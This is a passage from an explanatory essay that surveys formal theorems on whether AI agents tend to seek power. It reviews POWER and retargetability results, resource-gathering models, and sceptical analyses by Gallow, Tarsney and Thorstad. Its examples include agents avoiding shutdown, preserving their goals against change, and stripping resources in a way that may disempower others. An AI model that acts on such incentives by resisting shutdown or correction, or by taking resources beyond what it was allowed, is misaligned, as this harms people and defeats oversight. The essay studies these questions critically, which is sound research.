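In the last two rows of the table, Nora ranks the destinations in the same order, but her choice changes because she likes the cinema more in one row than in the other. With four outcomes, an agent prefers the veto exactly when its two middle outcomes are together worth more than its best and worst together. So even an observer who knew Nora's complete ranking of the destinations might not know which position she would choose.

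Measures that give every position a number have the same problem. Tarsney's average over events, for example, gives the veto and the boost exactly the same value, about 0.65. The two positions also make equally large sets of lotteries available. A tie would be the correct prediction if the four utilities were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, since a random agent would then be equally likely to choose either position, but it is badly wrong for the two distributions above.

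Knowing the distribution of goals doesn't always produce a consistent ranking either. Among agents who each want a single outcome, two thirds choose lottery B over lottery A, two thirds choose lottery C over B, and two thirds choose A over C. An observer could predict each choice but couldn't rank the three lotteries by how likely agents are to choose them.

### What an observer can predict

Tarsney traces the incompleteness to a difference between agents that are easy to please and those that are hard to please. A retired man who enjoys almost any ordinary day mainly wants protection against the few things that would spoil it. An athlete who cares only about an Olympic gold medal wants anything that improves her chance of winning, and has little use for insurance against the many ways of losing. Both want power, but of different kinds. An agent that finds about half of the possible outcomes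 good and half bad wants instead to be sure of getting a good one, and cares little which.

To predict such choices, an observer therefore needs to know something about the pattern of an agent's utilities, but not necessarily which outcomes it likes. For example, an observer who learned that a training method tends to produce agents that are hard to please could predict that those agents would choose the boost, without knowing what any of them wanted. Tarsney's conditions leave out this kind of information.

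When one of the relations does rank two positions, the prediction requires no such information, though strict convergence may mean only a majority as thin as the one for the mystery ticket. Tarsney leaves calculating actual probabilities to later work because it requires a precise goal distribution. He also notes that most real choices involve trade-offs that his relations can't rank, and he expects his positive results to be more informative about agents with a chance of nearly absolute power.

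Thorstad's objection to theorems of this kind is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He directs this at Turner and colleagues, but it would also apply to Tarsney's symmetric distributions if they described how agents get their goals. Tarsney instead uses them to describe an observer's ignorance of an agent's goals, and he doesn't argue that the goals of real artificial agents are close to random.

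The debate was still open at the end of 2025, according to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* (2025), which replies to critics of their work on how humanity might survive advanced AI. They cite Gallow's doubts and Tarsney's paper, and suggest strengthening the case for convergence by assuming more about an agent's surroundings. They imagine AI systems in hostile conditions, where people constantly destroy and replace them, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals.

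Such facts would not tell an observer whether an agent is easy or hard to please, so they don't remove the obstacle in Proposition 5, but they could make it matter less often. An agent that expects deletion tomorrow faces a single lottery that it can't control, and many alternatives might include that lottery and add others. An agent with a comfortable life and many options would usually have to give up some of them to gain power, and Tarsney's relations would then leave the choice unranked.

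## What do the theorems about reward-maximising agents show?

Tarsney's agents care only about how a decision tree ends. In reinforcement learning, which trains programs by giving them numerical rewards, researchers usually model an agent that collects a reward at every step and never stops acting. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorems about power for such agents. Some researchers had predicted that intelligent machines would seek power, and others had replied that this projects human instincts onto them. Turner and colleagues argue that the tendency comes from the structure of the agent's environment and needs no such instincts.

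### States, rewards and discounting

Their model is a Markov decision process. It has a finite number of *states*, which are the situations the agent can be in, and of *actions*. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A *reward function* assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives each time it is there. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state.

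The *discount rate*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 counts as γ if it comes one step later and γ² if two steps later. The agent's *return* is the sum of its discounted rewards, and an *optimal policy* gives it the highest expected return. A patient agent has a γ close to 1.

Suppose a cleaning robot is at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a dock and switches off for good. If it goes right, it enters a hall that leads to the kitchen and the garden. It can stay in either of these or move between them, but it can't return to the hall. In the model, the robot keeps collecting the dock's reward even when it is off, so a reward function can make shutdown the best outcome. If the dock's reward is 3 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the robot's return in the dock is 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + ... = 30.

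### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s*, they define

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V(*s*) is the best return the agent can get starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The remaining rewards start one step later, so each includes a factor of γ, which dividing by γ removes. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into an amount per step. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by the goal distribution.

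For the robot in the dock, V − R is 30 − 3 = 27, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 3, the reward it collects at each step. Now suppose the rewards for the dock, the kitchen and the garden are 3, 2 and 1 in an unknown order, with all six orders equally likely. The POWER of the dock is then the average of 3, 2 and 1, which is 2. From the hall, the robot can choose the better of the kitchen and the garden. The better reward is 3 in four of the six orders and 2 in the other two, so the POWER of the hall is about 2.67.

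Turner and colleagues prefer this measure to empowerment, which depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. Empowerment can also miss some kinds of control. For example, a traveller who can choose her lunch stop and destination separately has the same empowerment as one whose lunch stop determines her destination, if both can reach the same number of places at each step. But the first traveller can satisfy more combinations of wishes.

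POWER has its own odd consequences because it assumes that the agent will find the best policy. Someone filling in a lottery ticket could write down the winning numbers, but she doesn't have the power to win in any ordinary sense. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that counts only the policies an agent knows how to find, and this version increases as the agent learns.

The measure also depends on the goal distribution. If only the dock ever has a positive reward, and every other state's reward is zero, the dock has more POWER than the hall. To say which states generally have more POWER, Turner and colleagues need a way to compare goal distributions.

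### Counting rearrangements

Suppose the robot is so patient that it cares only about where it ends up. The table shows the six ways to assign the three rewards.

| Dock | Kitchen | Garden | Best direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases because two of the three places are on that side. The count is the same for any three different rewards.

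Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its *orbit*. They say going right is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour going right as favour going left. Reward functions that favour neither direction don't count, and the two numbers can be equal, so "most" can mean exactly half of those that do count.

Turner and colleagues apply the same definition to goal distributions, by rearranging which states get which rewards throughout the distribution. Rearranging a symmetric distribution doesn't change it, so for an observer whose distribution is symmetric, like Tarsney's, a result about most distributions becomes a result about probabilities. For other observers it remains a count of distributions, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

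### More options give more POWER

Turner and colleagues compare what an agent can do from different states by adding up the discounted time each policy spends in each state. They call the result a *visit distribution*, and ignore those that are never uniquely best. For example, alternating for ever between the kitchen and the garden is never better for the robot than staying in whichever has the higher reward.

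Their first main theorem compares two states, such as the kitchen and the dock. Suppose we can swap some pairs of states so that everything worth doing from the dock becomes something the agent can do from the kitchen. Then, for every discount rate, the kitchen has at least as much POWER as the dock under most goal distributions. The condition holds here because the robot can only stay in the dock once it is there, and swapping the dock and the kitchen turns this into staying in the kitchen.

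The proof pairs up goal distributions. If a distribution gives the dock more POWER than the kitchen, swapping the rewards of the two states gives the kitchen at least as much POWER as the dock had before, and the dock no more than the kitchen had before. Each distribution that gives more POWER to the dock therefore has its own partner that gives more to the kitchen, so those that favour the dock can't be in the majority.

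The robot can also go from the kitchen to the garden and stay there, an option with no counterpart at the dock. Turner and colleagues prove that when the larger set contains something extra that is worth doing, the reverse claim is false, so for at least one goal distribution, more rearrangements favour the kitchen than the dock. Tarsney's strict convergence is more demanding, because it requires the larger position to win under every distribution he allows.

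### When keeping options open is optimal

A state with more POWER isn't always worth going to, so Turner and colleagues prove a separate theorem about actions. For going right to be optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount rate, two conditions are sufficient:

- What the agent can do after going right contains a relabelled copy of what it can do after going left, where the relabelling only swaps pairs of states.
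- From the fork, the agent can reach the states on either side only by going left or right there, or by an action with the same effect.

Going right also leads to at least as much POWER under most goal distributions if the first condition holds and the agent can't return to the fork after going left.

The robot's fork doesn't meet the first condition, because the dock is one step away and the kitchen is two. If we put a passage between the fork and the dock, we can swap the passage with the hall and the dock with the kitchen, and the theorem applies. Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy.

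Suppose the dock is again one step away, but the robot must pass through the hall and then a stairwell to reach the kitchen or the garden. One state has a reward of −1 and every other state has a reward of 0. If the dock has the −1, the robot should go right. If the hall or the stairwell has it, the robot should go left. If any other state has it, the two directions are equally good, because the robot can avoid the kitchen by staying in the garden, and vice versa. With the extra step, two rearrangements therefore favour shutdown and only one favours going right, for every γ between 0 and 1, even though going right keeps more options open.

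### The step to shutdown

To get a more general result about shutdown, Turner and colleagues consider agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. This average depends on which states the agent keeps visiting in the long run, so a few low-reward steps on the way to those states make no difference.

Their theorem for these agents compares two sets of long-run patterns. If one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, and the patterns in these sets share no states with any other pattern worth choosing, then for most reward functions the larger set contains an optimal pattern at least as often as the smaller one. So for any particular state, most reward functions don't make it best to end up there, provided the agent could also stay somewhere else. If there are at least two other places to stay, as there are for the robot, the reverse claim is false.

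Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so an agent that wants to end up elsewhere must avoid it. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player avoids ghosts in a maze. If moving left means immediate death, moving right is best for most reward functions, because survival allows thousands of long-run patterns and death allows only one. This holds even though most of these reward functions are unrelated to the game's usual score.

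The theorem applies as much to a spot in the middle of a room as it does to shutdown. A robot whose goal is unknown probably won't settle on that spot, though it may pass through. Shutdown differs only because the robot can't pass through it and keep going. The argument compares one state with all the other places the agent might stay, so it depends on how many states the modeller uses to represent shutdown. Thorstad shows this by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states.

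Thorstad also gives a simplified presentation in which shutdown avoidance follows, for every discount rate, from the theorem about keeping options open. But the first condition fails in his example, as it does for the robot, because the shutdown state is one step away, while the agent must pass through an entrance to reach the places where it could stay. A reward function that gives entrances low reward can reverse the count.

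Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so if an action leads to strictly more POWER for a perfectly patient agent, it also does so for a sufficiently patient one. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work.

### When POWER is a detour

Seeking POWER may not be best, even for a very patient agent. Suppose a robot can go directly to a hall that leads to the kitchen and the garden, or go first to a landing, where it can stay or continue to the hall. The landing gives it three places to stay and the hall only two. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the POWER of the landing is close to 3/4 and that of the hall is 2/3.

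But going to the landing is best only if the landing has the highest reward of the three places, which has a probability of one third. Otherwise the robot should go directly to the hall, since stopping at the landing delays its arrival in the kitchen or the garden. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same figures to prove that more POWER doesn't imply a higher chance of being optimal.

The value claim can therefore be true in the paper's own model when the pursuit claim is false. The landing gives the robot a better average result than the hall, but two thirds of the time the robot should not go to the landing. The paper's title describes what happens when the surroundings have the right symmetries.

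### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely find the best policy, so Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with a property they call *retargetability*. They consider any decision rule that takes an input, such as a utility function, and assigns a probability to each outcome.

Let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes. A rule is retargetable from *A* to *B* if there is a rearrangement that turns every input that makes *A* more likely than *B* into one that makes *B* more likely than *A*. If *n* rearrangements each do this, and no two of them ever produce the same new input, then every orbit contains at least *n* times as many inputs that favour *B* as inputs that favour *A*.

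In their version of Pac-Man, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. If a player who maximises utility chooses death, swapping the utility of death with that of either fruit will make the player choose to survive. Because there are two such swaps, at least twice as many utility functions favour survival as death. Turner and colleagues had conjectured that a choice leading to 500 times as many options would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli proved this, given suitable symmetries.

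Several other rules behave similarly. The table counts how many of the six orders make survival more likely than death, or the reverse.

| Rule | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
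| Always choose death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Only the last rule isn't retargetable towards survival, because it ignores its input and always chooses death. The fourth rule also ignores its input, but it gives survival a probability of two thirds. A player who acted at random at every step would instead go left or right at the first fork with equal probability.

These results are more general than those about optimal policies, but they explain less about why an agent would want power. The rule that chooses an outcome at random doesn't benefit from having more options. It tends to survive only because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. A theorem that also covers this rule can support a prediction about behaviour, but it can't show that survival is useful.

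The prediction also depends on whether the rule assigns value to moves or to where they lead. Turner and Tadepalli consider the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character exploring a temple full of traps starts with five possible moves. Suppose only one of them, climbing down a ladder, would keep the character alive. A rule that assigns value to the moves themselves will usually choose one of the other four, and the character will die, whereas a rule that assigns value to where the character ends up will usually choose the ladder, because the character can reach many more places by surviving.

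Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. DQN, an early method for training game-playing programs, couldn't produce a program that left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so rearranging the rewards couldn't get one out. Go-Explore, a later method, explored the game well enough that different rewards could probably send its programs to different places. They speculate that sufficiently advanced training will, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world. They list exceptions, including agents whose goals agree with human interests and agents that can be retargeted only between actions, not between final outcomes.

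In 2023 Turner became much more critical of this line of work. He added a note to *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, an earlier post about his theorems, saying its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He rejected two of its assumptions, that the reward function is the trained agent's goal and that real policies are optimal. The retargetability theorem needs neither assumption. It applies to any training process whose results change in the right way when the rewards change, but it doesn't show that real training processes have this property.

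### An agent that gathers resources

None of these theorems includes resources, which most people would count as power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model around resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a utility to each region's final state and chooses the complete strategy that maximises the total.

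They call a series of actions in one region a *cheap lunch* if every action returns at least the resources it used and some action produces new ones. Their example is building solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. Strictly, this fits the definition only if the panels return the energy within the same step.

Suppose an agent wants as many roses as possible in its garden and is indifferent to the meadow next door. It can grow 10 roses with its own water and 14 if it also pumps water from a spring in the meadow, and pumping is a cheap lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three things about such cases:

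- If the agent can pump without taking resources away from an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the meadow, even if the agent has no use for them.
- If the water allows a better result in the garden than the agent could achieve without it, every optimal strategy takes something from the meadow.
- The same is true if the agent cares about the meadow, as long as the gain in the garden is larger than the difference between the best and worst states of the meadow.

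In this example the gain is worth 4 roses. If the best and worst states of the meadow differ by the equivalent of 3 roses, the agent will still take water. If they differ by 5, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do, and the agent may leave the spring alone.

The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. They are useful mainly because they make the assumptions explicit. They assume that the agent knows exactly what every action will do and can act in all regions at once, so pumping doesn't reduce the time it spends on the roses. They also assume that it can store resources it doesn't need and that only the final state matters. A cheap lunch therefore has none of the drawbacks that made it a mistake for Nora to queue for her rail pass.

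Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that most agents will have a strong incentive to gather resources in this way. Their theorems show what an agent will do if it cares little enough about a region, but not how many agents or goals meet that condition. To conclude that most agents will strip the meadow, we would also have to argue that most agents care little about meadows.

They also write that rational agents will tend to take all available resources, but the theorems guarantee only that an optimal strategy takes some. They support the stronger claim with an example in which each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, which it doesn't care about. If the other regions have enough 0s for it to change, it destroys every bit in that region except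 perhaps one. If it did care about the region, it would leave at most one 0 there, and every other bit would be either set to 1 or destroyed. The agent behaves this way because it can always use another unit of energy. An agent that needed only ten units would not have to destroy the whole region.

### From options to resources and other agents

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They call this an extrapolation from their results, and Thorstad points out that they offer no extended argument for it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he adds that their theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and don't directly show that agents will pursue power.

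Neither part of the conjecture follows from the theorems. To show that agents accumulate money, for example, we would have to compare the options an agent has after earning it with the options it would have had otherwise. Earning money takes time and rules out some alternatives, so the options available afterwards may not include a relabelled copy of those available before. The theorems apply much more easily to a resource the agent is given than to one it has to work for.

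The other part concerns harm to others. The model has only one decision-maker, so anyone else is just part of the surroundings, and the theorems don't measure their power. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources, but they include other agents only as part of a region whose response the main agent can predict. A proof of the conjecture would need to include resources that take effort to obtain, other agents who may resist or trade, and a way to count the goals for which taking those resources is still worthwhile.

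## Does the conclusion hold when goals can concern anything at all?

Nora's friend assumed that Nora cares only about where she spends Saturday. But if her brother earns a commission on coast tickets, she may also care whether she gets to the coast on a ticket or a pass, which would make these different outcomes for her. People often care about how they get what they want. A climber who wants to reach the summit on foot has no use for a helicopter. The theorems about power mostly describe outcomes without including how they were reached. Gallow includes this, and asks which acts an agent with random desires would choose.

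### Small worlds and grand worlds

In a *small-world decision*, at least one outcome could result from more than one act. In a *grand-world decision*, every outcome includes the act that led to it, so no two acts can lead to the same outcome. Gallow adapted the terms from the decision theorist Leonard Savage. Nora's choice between the ticket and the pass is a small-world decision if the possible outcomes are the coast, the museum and home. It becomes a grand-world decision if we count "coast by ticket" and "coast by pass" as different outcomes, and do the same for home.

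To show the difference, Gallow returns to Sia, his imaginary superintelligent agent, but now we don't know what she wants. For every outcome, Sia has an act that is certain to bring it about, and she also has one uncertain act that might bring about any of them. In the small-world version, no desires could make the uncertain act better than all the others, because she can choose the act that guarantees her favourite outcome. In the grand-world version, she might prefer the uncertain act because she likes not knowing what the future holds.

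Gallow proves that for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many possible desires would make that act better than all the alternatives. We can construct such a desire by giving a high utility to every outcome in which Sia performs the act and a lower utility to every other outcome. Some human goals have this form. For example, someone who has sworn never to gamble again may refuse a bet no matter how much it pays.

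Gallow thinks that predictions about superintelligent machines should use grand-world decisions, because real agents face them. He imagines that Sia most wants to calculate digits of π and could take a break to use humanity's atoms for something else. He says we shouldn't assume that she would be willing to interrupt her work. That seems right, but a small-world description could also capture her reason not to. The break delays the digits, and the description would include that loss if it recorded how many digits she had at each time. Grand worlds matter when an agent cares about the act itself, for example because it objects to killing people.

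### Random desires

Gallow spreads probabilities over all the desires Sia might have, subject to three main conditions:

- We expect every outcome to satisfy her equally well. Call this common average μ.
- For each outcome, her utility is as likely to be a given distance above μ as the same distance below it.
- Learning how much she likes some outcomes tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

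Some distributions that Tarsney allows violate these conditions. For example, an agent might almost certainly love one outcome and care little about the rest. Its utility for the coast is then usually low and occasionally high, so its values aren't spread evenly around their average. And if we learn that the agent loves the coast, we can infer that it probably doesn't love the museum.

Gallow proves from his conditions that if two acts have different expected consequences, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. One way to see why is to pair each set of desires with its mirror image, in which every utility above μ becomes one equally far below it, and vice versa. The two sets are equally probable. Expected utility is a weighted average, so if Sia prefers a sure trip to the museum to an 80 per cent chance of the coast, with the mirrored desires she would prefer the chance of the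 coast. The result holds in small worlds too.

The argument applies to single acts and to complete plans, but not to a choice between positions in which Sia still has decisions to make, because her mirror image may decide differently later. For example, if Nora likes the museum best, she prefers the pass to the coast ticket. Her mirror image likes the museum least, so she is indifferent between the two rather than preferring the ticket. Gallow's even odds are therefore compatible with Tarsney's finding that random agents tend to choose the pass.

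### Acts that leave less to chance

Even odds between every pair of acts don't make all acts equally likely to be the best of three or more. For this result Gallow also assumes that Sia's utility for each outcome follows the same normal distribution, or bell curve. He measures how little an act *A* leaves to chance by its *magnitude*,

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(*W*)²)

where P(*W*) is the probability that *A* leads to outcome *W*, and the sum is over all outcomes. An act with one certain outcome has magnitude 1. If it has *k* equally likely outcomes, its magnitude is 1/√*k*. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision with at least three acts, raising an act's magnitude while leaving the other acts unchanged makes it more likely to be the best.

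He illustrates this with three acts whose chances of being best are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The acts in this table have the same chances:

| Act | Magnitude | Chance of being best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One certain outcome | 1 | 38% |
| Two equally likely outcomes | 0.71 | 33% |
| Four equally likely outcomes | 0.50 | 29% |

An act with many possible outcomes usually has some that Sia likes and some that she dislikes, so its expected utility tends to stay close to μ. The expected utility of an act with one certain outcome varies more, so that act is more often the best of the three and also more often the worst.

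Gallow doubts that this bias favours the items on Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is cleverer. Keeping a highly disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they responded.

The magnitude also depends on how much detail we use to describe outcomes. Suppose we record whether a coin tossed in Paris lands heads. An act with one certain outcome now has two equally likely ones, and its magnitude falls to 0.71. If we record the coin for every act, all the magnitudes fall by the same factor, so the chances in the table don't change. The chances change only if we describe some acts in more detail than others.

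### The least likely act

Gallow also proves that in a grand-world decision with *n* acts, Sia has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of choosing any given act. This proof doesn't assume bell curves. An act has an even chance of beating any one alternative. If we learn that it beats one of them, its expected utility is probably high, so it is at least as likely as before to beat the next. Multiplying together one factor of ½ for each of the *n* − 1 alternatives therefore gives the lower bound.

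The bound is 25 per cent for three acts, 12.5 per cent for four and about 0.2 per cent for ten. An act that leaves nearly everything to chance can come close to the bound, because its expected utility hardly differs from μ and so it is best only if all the alternatives turn out worse than average.

Gallow calls a kind of act convergent, in a weak sense, if its chance of being chosen from *n* available acts is greater than 1/*n*. He stresses that such an act can still be very unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will almost certainly say neither. The same caution applies to his lower bound, because if one of ten available acts is a disaster, even a 0.2 per cent chance of choosing it may be too high.

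### Taking a prize or waiting

Gallow does find a bias towards choices that leave more options open. In his example *Take or Wait*, Sia is offered a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are five prizes, all known to her in advance, and she must take the last one if she reaches it. Each outcome includes both what she chose and which prize she received.

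Sia has five complete plans, each leading to one certain outcome. If her utilities for the outcomes are independent and have the same distribution, each plan is equally likely to be the best. Four of the five plans begin with waiting, so the probability that she waits on the first day is four in five. This holds whether she is a resolute chooser, who picks a whole plan and sticks to it, or a sophisticated one, who first predicts her own later choices.

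A similar argument supports one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of one's final goals. Gallow imagines that Sia will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and that she can first change her desires so that she will certainly choose *a*. If she cares only about which one she gets, half of her possible desires favour *b* and give her a reason to keep them. The other half favour *a*, which she would choose either way, so they leave her indifferent. If she settles ties by coin toss, she keeps her desires three times in four. In the grand-world version, she may also care about the change itself. She then compares changing and getting *a* with the better of two outcomes, getting *a* without changing and getting *b* without changing. If all three are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.

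This bias also depends on the decision. Suppose Sia wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right-hand button, and pressing that one makes her want the left-hand one again. If she insists on keeping her present goal, she can never press the left-hand button.

### Why more choices can mean more danger

Gallow's Russian roulette case shows that a bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival, because playing brings the chance to play again, while the safe option ends the game. Suppose that, in a short version, Sia can play at most twice, and the outcomes record when she stopped or died. If her utilities for these outcomes are independent and normally distributed, she risks her life at least once about 64 per cent of the time, compared with half the time if she could play only once.

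The figure would be two thirds if her three plans were equally likely to be best. It is a little lower because the two plans that include roulette leave more to chance. Gallow's two biases favor different choices here.

The example assumes that Sia is as likely to prefer being dead as being alive, which is true of very few people. Gallow would reply that ignorance about her desires requires this assumption. A defender of convergence could instead say that death is bad for most goals because it removes later opportunities. But in this game the safe option also removes all later choices, so survival brings no further opportunities. The case for roulette would be much weaker if survivors of either option went on to make many more choices.

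### Acts that improve one's later position

A reader of the draft Gallow posted online objected that none of his models included acts like those on Bostrom's list. The reader argued that convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later, which a model of a single choice can't represent. The reader proposed a model with a million time steps, in which an agent could make small changes to its surroundings or first develop technology that made its later changes larger. Most random goals would then seem to favour developing the technology early.

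Gallow replied that his proofs covered every decision of a given kind, and that he had extended the results to sequences of choices. If Sia is a resolute chooser, meaning that she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. He thought the greater number of plans to gain power would count in their favor and their lower predictability would count against them, but he had no idea which effect would be stronger in the reader's example.

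The reader answered that even odds between any two complete plans don't determine what Sia will do first. Nearly all the plans that are best for some goal might start with developing better technology, even if each has only an even chance of being better than any given other plan. To remove both of the biases Gallow described, the reader suggested a version without uncertainty in which developing technology left the number of later actions unchanged.

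The logical point is correct, but whether that version favours technology depends on what the goals are about. Suppose Sia has ten turns with a dial that starts at 0. On each turn, she can move it one notch up or down, or leave it alone. On the first turn, she can instead fit a longer handle that makes every later move ten notches. If she wants the dial as high as possible, she should fit the handle, because she can then reach 90 instead of 10. She should also fit it if she wants the dial as low as possible.

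Now suppose her goals can concern the complete history of what she does with the dial, and her utilities for different histories are independent and have the same distribution. There are 4 × 3⁹ = 78,732 histories, each equally likely to be her favourite. A quarter of them begin with fitting the handle, so she fits it one time in four, no more often than any other first move. The longer handle gives her no more control over which history she gets, even though it gives her much more control over the dial.

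The reader conceded that the example depends a little on how we distribute probabilities over desires. The dial version depends almost entirely on that distribution. Greater control over the dial is likely to be useful if similar histories tend to have similar utilities, but if each history's utility is unrelated to the others, only the number of available histories matters.

### How far Gallow and Tarsney disagree

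Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about power partly because they describe outcomes differently. Neither paper works out what happens to Tarsney's relations in a grand world, but we can infer it from his definitions.

Under inclusion, the more powerful position must offer every lottery the other offers. If outcomes record acts, every lottery Nora can get by buying the ticket gives all its probability to outcomes such as "coast by ticket", which have no probability under the pass. The two positions have no lottery in common, so neither includes the other. The same is true whenever different acts lead to the two positions. Interiority is stricter than inclusion, so it can't hold either.

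Permuted interiority also fails, even though it lets us relabel outcomes first. It requires the larger position to have an interior, and a position with an interior must offer some lottery that gives every outcome a nonzero chance. The pass offers no such lottery, because it can't lead to "coast by ticket". Tarsney does apply this relation in an appendix to two positions with no outcomes in common, but the larger position in that example has no interior.

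Permuted inclusion can still hold. If we swap "coast by ticket" with "coast by pass" and "home by ticket" with "home by pass", everything the ticket offers becomes something the pass offers, and the pass also offers the museum. Because this relabelling only swaps pairs, the gap in Tarsney's proof does not affect this example.

His Proposition 3 guarantees only weak convergence. But his counterexample to strict convergence uses two positions that can lead to the same three outcomes, which is impossible in a grand world. When two positions share no outcomes, his assumptions imply that a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger one:

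1. By symmetry, the agent is as likely to prefer the ticket to its relabelled copy within the pass as the reverse.
2. Some agents slightly prefer the ticket to that copy, but prefer a trip to the museum by pass to both. Since the ticket and the pass have separate outcomes, nothing rules out this combination, and regularity gives it a positive probability.
3. These agents buy the pass even though they prefer the ticket to its copy, which tips the balance towards the pass.

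So grand worlds weaken Tarsney's positive results without removing them. Suppose all the trains are certain to run, and ignore ties between destinations. In the small-world version, nobody prefers the ticket, and two thirds of random agents buy the pass if those who are indifferent toss a coin. In the grand-world version, three of the five outcomes require the pass, so under a symmetric distribution three fifths of agents buy it and the other two fifths strictly prefer the ticket.

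Take or Wait works the same way. Waiting offers a relabelled copy of taking the first prize, plus three further prizes. What remains of Tarsney's result in a grand world is therefore close to Gallow's bias towards more choices. The two differ in the roulette case. The safe option offers one certain outcome, and no plan that begins with roulette makes any outcome certain, so permuted inclusion doesn't rank roulette above safety.

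Survival also keeps some advantage if a living agent can do nothing and face the same probabilities as if it were dead, with the outcomes differing only in the label "alive". This condition is demanding because the probabilities must match exactly. It might not hold if doing nothing while alive carried slightly different risks from being dead.

Absolute convergence is impossible in a grand world, because for every act, some desires would make it the best one. Absolute power is also impossible, because an agent that has chosen one act can no longer bring about outcomes that include choosing a different one. Tarsney's conclusion already accepts that absolute convergence fails if agents may have preferences about their own actions, but he suspects that weak and strict convergence could survive. He suggests that, to an ignorant observer, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an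 attraction to it.

### Goals about whole histories

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related problem in an online exchange with Alexander Turner, whose theorems about power concern agents that collect rewards. Ngo had heard people argue that "most" utility functions lead to strong convergent instrumental goals, and replied that this depends on how we count utility functions. He imagined a very simple agent that takes some of its actions at random. Any simple utility function we propose will eventually conflict with one of those random actions, so to describe the agent as maximising utility, we would need an extremely complicated function that fits everything it does.

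If goals can concern whole histories, any behaviour is optimal for some utility function. We can give a utility of 1 to the history the agent produces and 0 to every other. This works even for behaviour that nobody would describe as pursuing a goal. If we count all these functions equally, what is true of most of them may have very little bearing on the agents we would normally say have goals.

Another participant suggested adding notes to the history, such as "the agent generated this action randomly". A simple utility function could then count the notes. Ngo answered that the notes would have to cover every procedure an agent might follow, including obeying moral rules or choosing actions in alphabetical order. He thought it would then be better to study the procedures directly and admit that utility functions were no longer useful.

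Turner shared Ngo's suspicion that convergence might not appear if utility functions are drawn uniformly from all those defined over whole histories. He still thought that most reward functions would produce it, because they have more structure. A reward function usually adds up rewards over time and depends on what the agent can observe at each step. It also tends to reward the same things in many situations, so an agent that finds a way to earn reward has a reason to protect that source of reward.

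Suppose a robot gets one point for every minute its camera shows a clean kitchen. It has a reason to protect its camera, its power supply and its access to the kitchen, because it needs them to keep earning points. A robot that gets a point for every minute its camera shows a dirty kitchen has the same reason. But a robot whose goal is one exact sequence of movements, ending when its battery runs out at noon, has no use for a second battery.

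Turner suggested that if we give simpler utility functions more weight, most of the weight might go to those that lead agents to seek power. In the dial example, "as high as possible" takes four words to describe, while a goal with an unrelated utility for every history needs a table with 78,732 entries. Favouring short descriptions would give goals like the first much more weight than counting every table equally.

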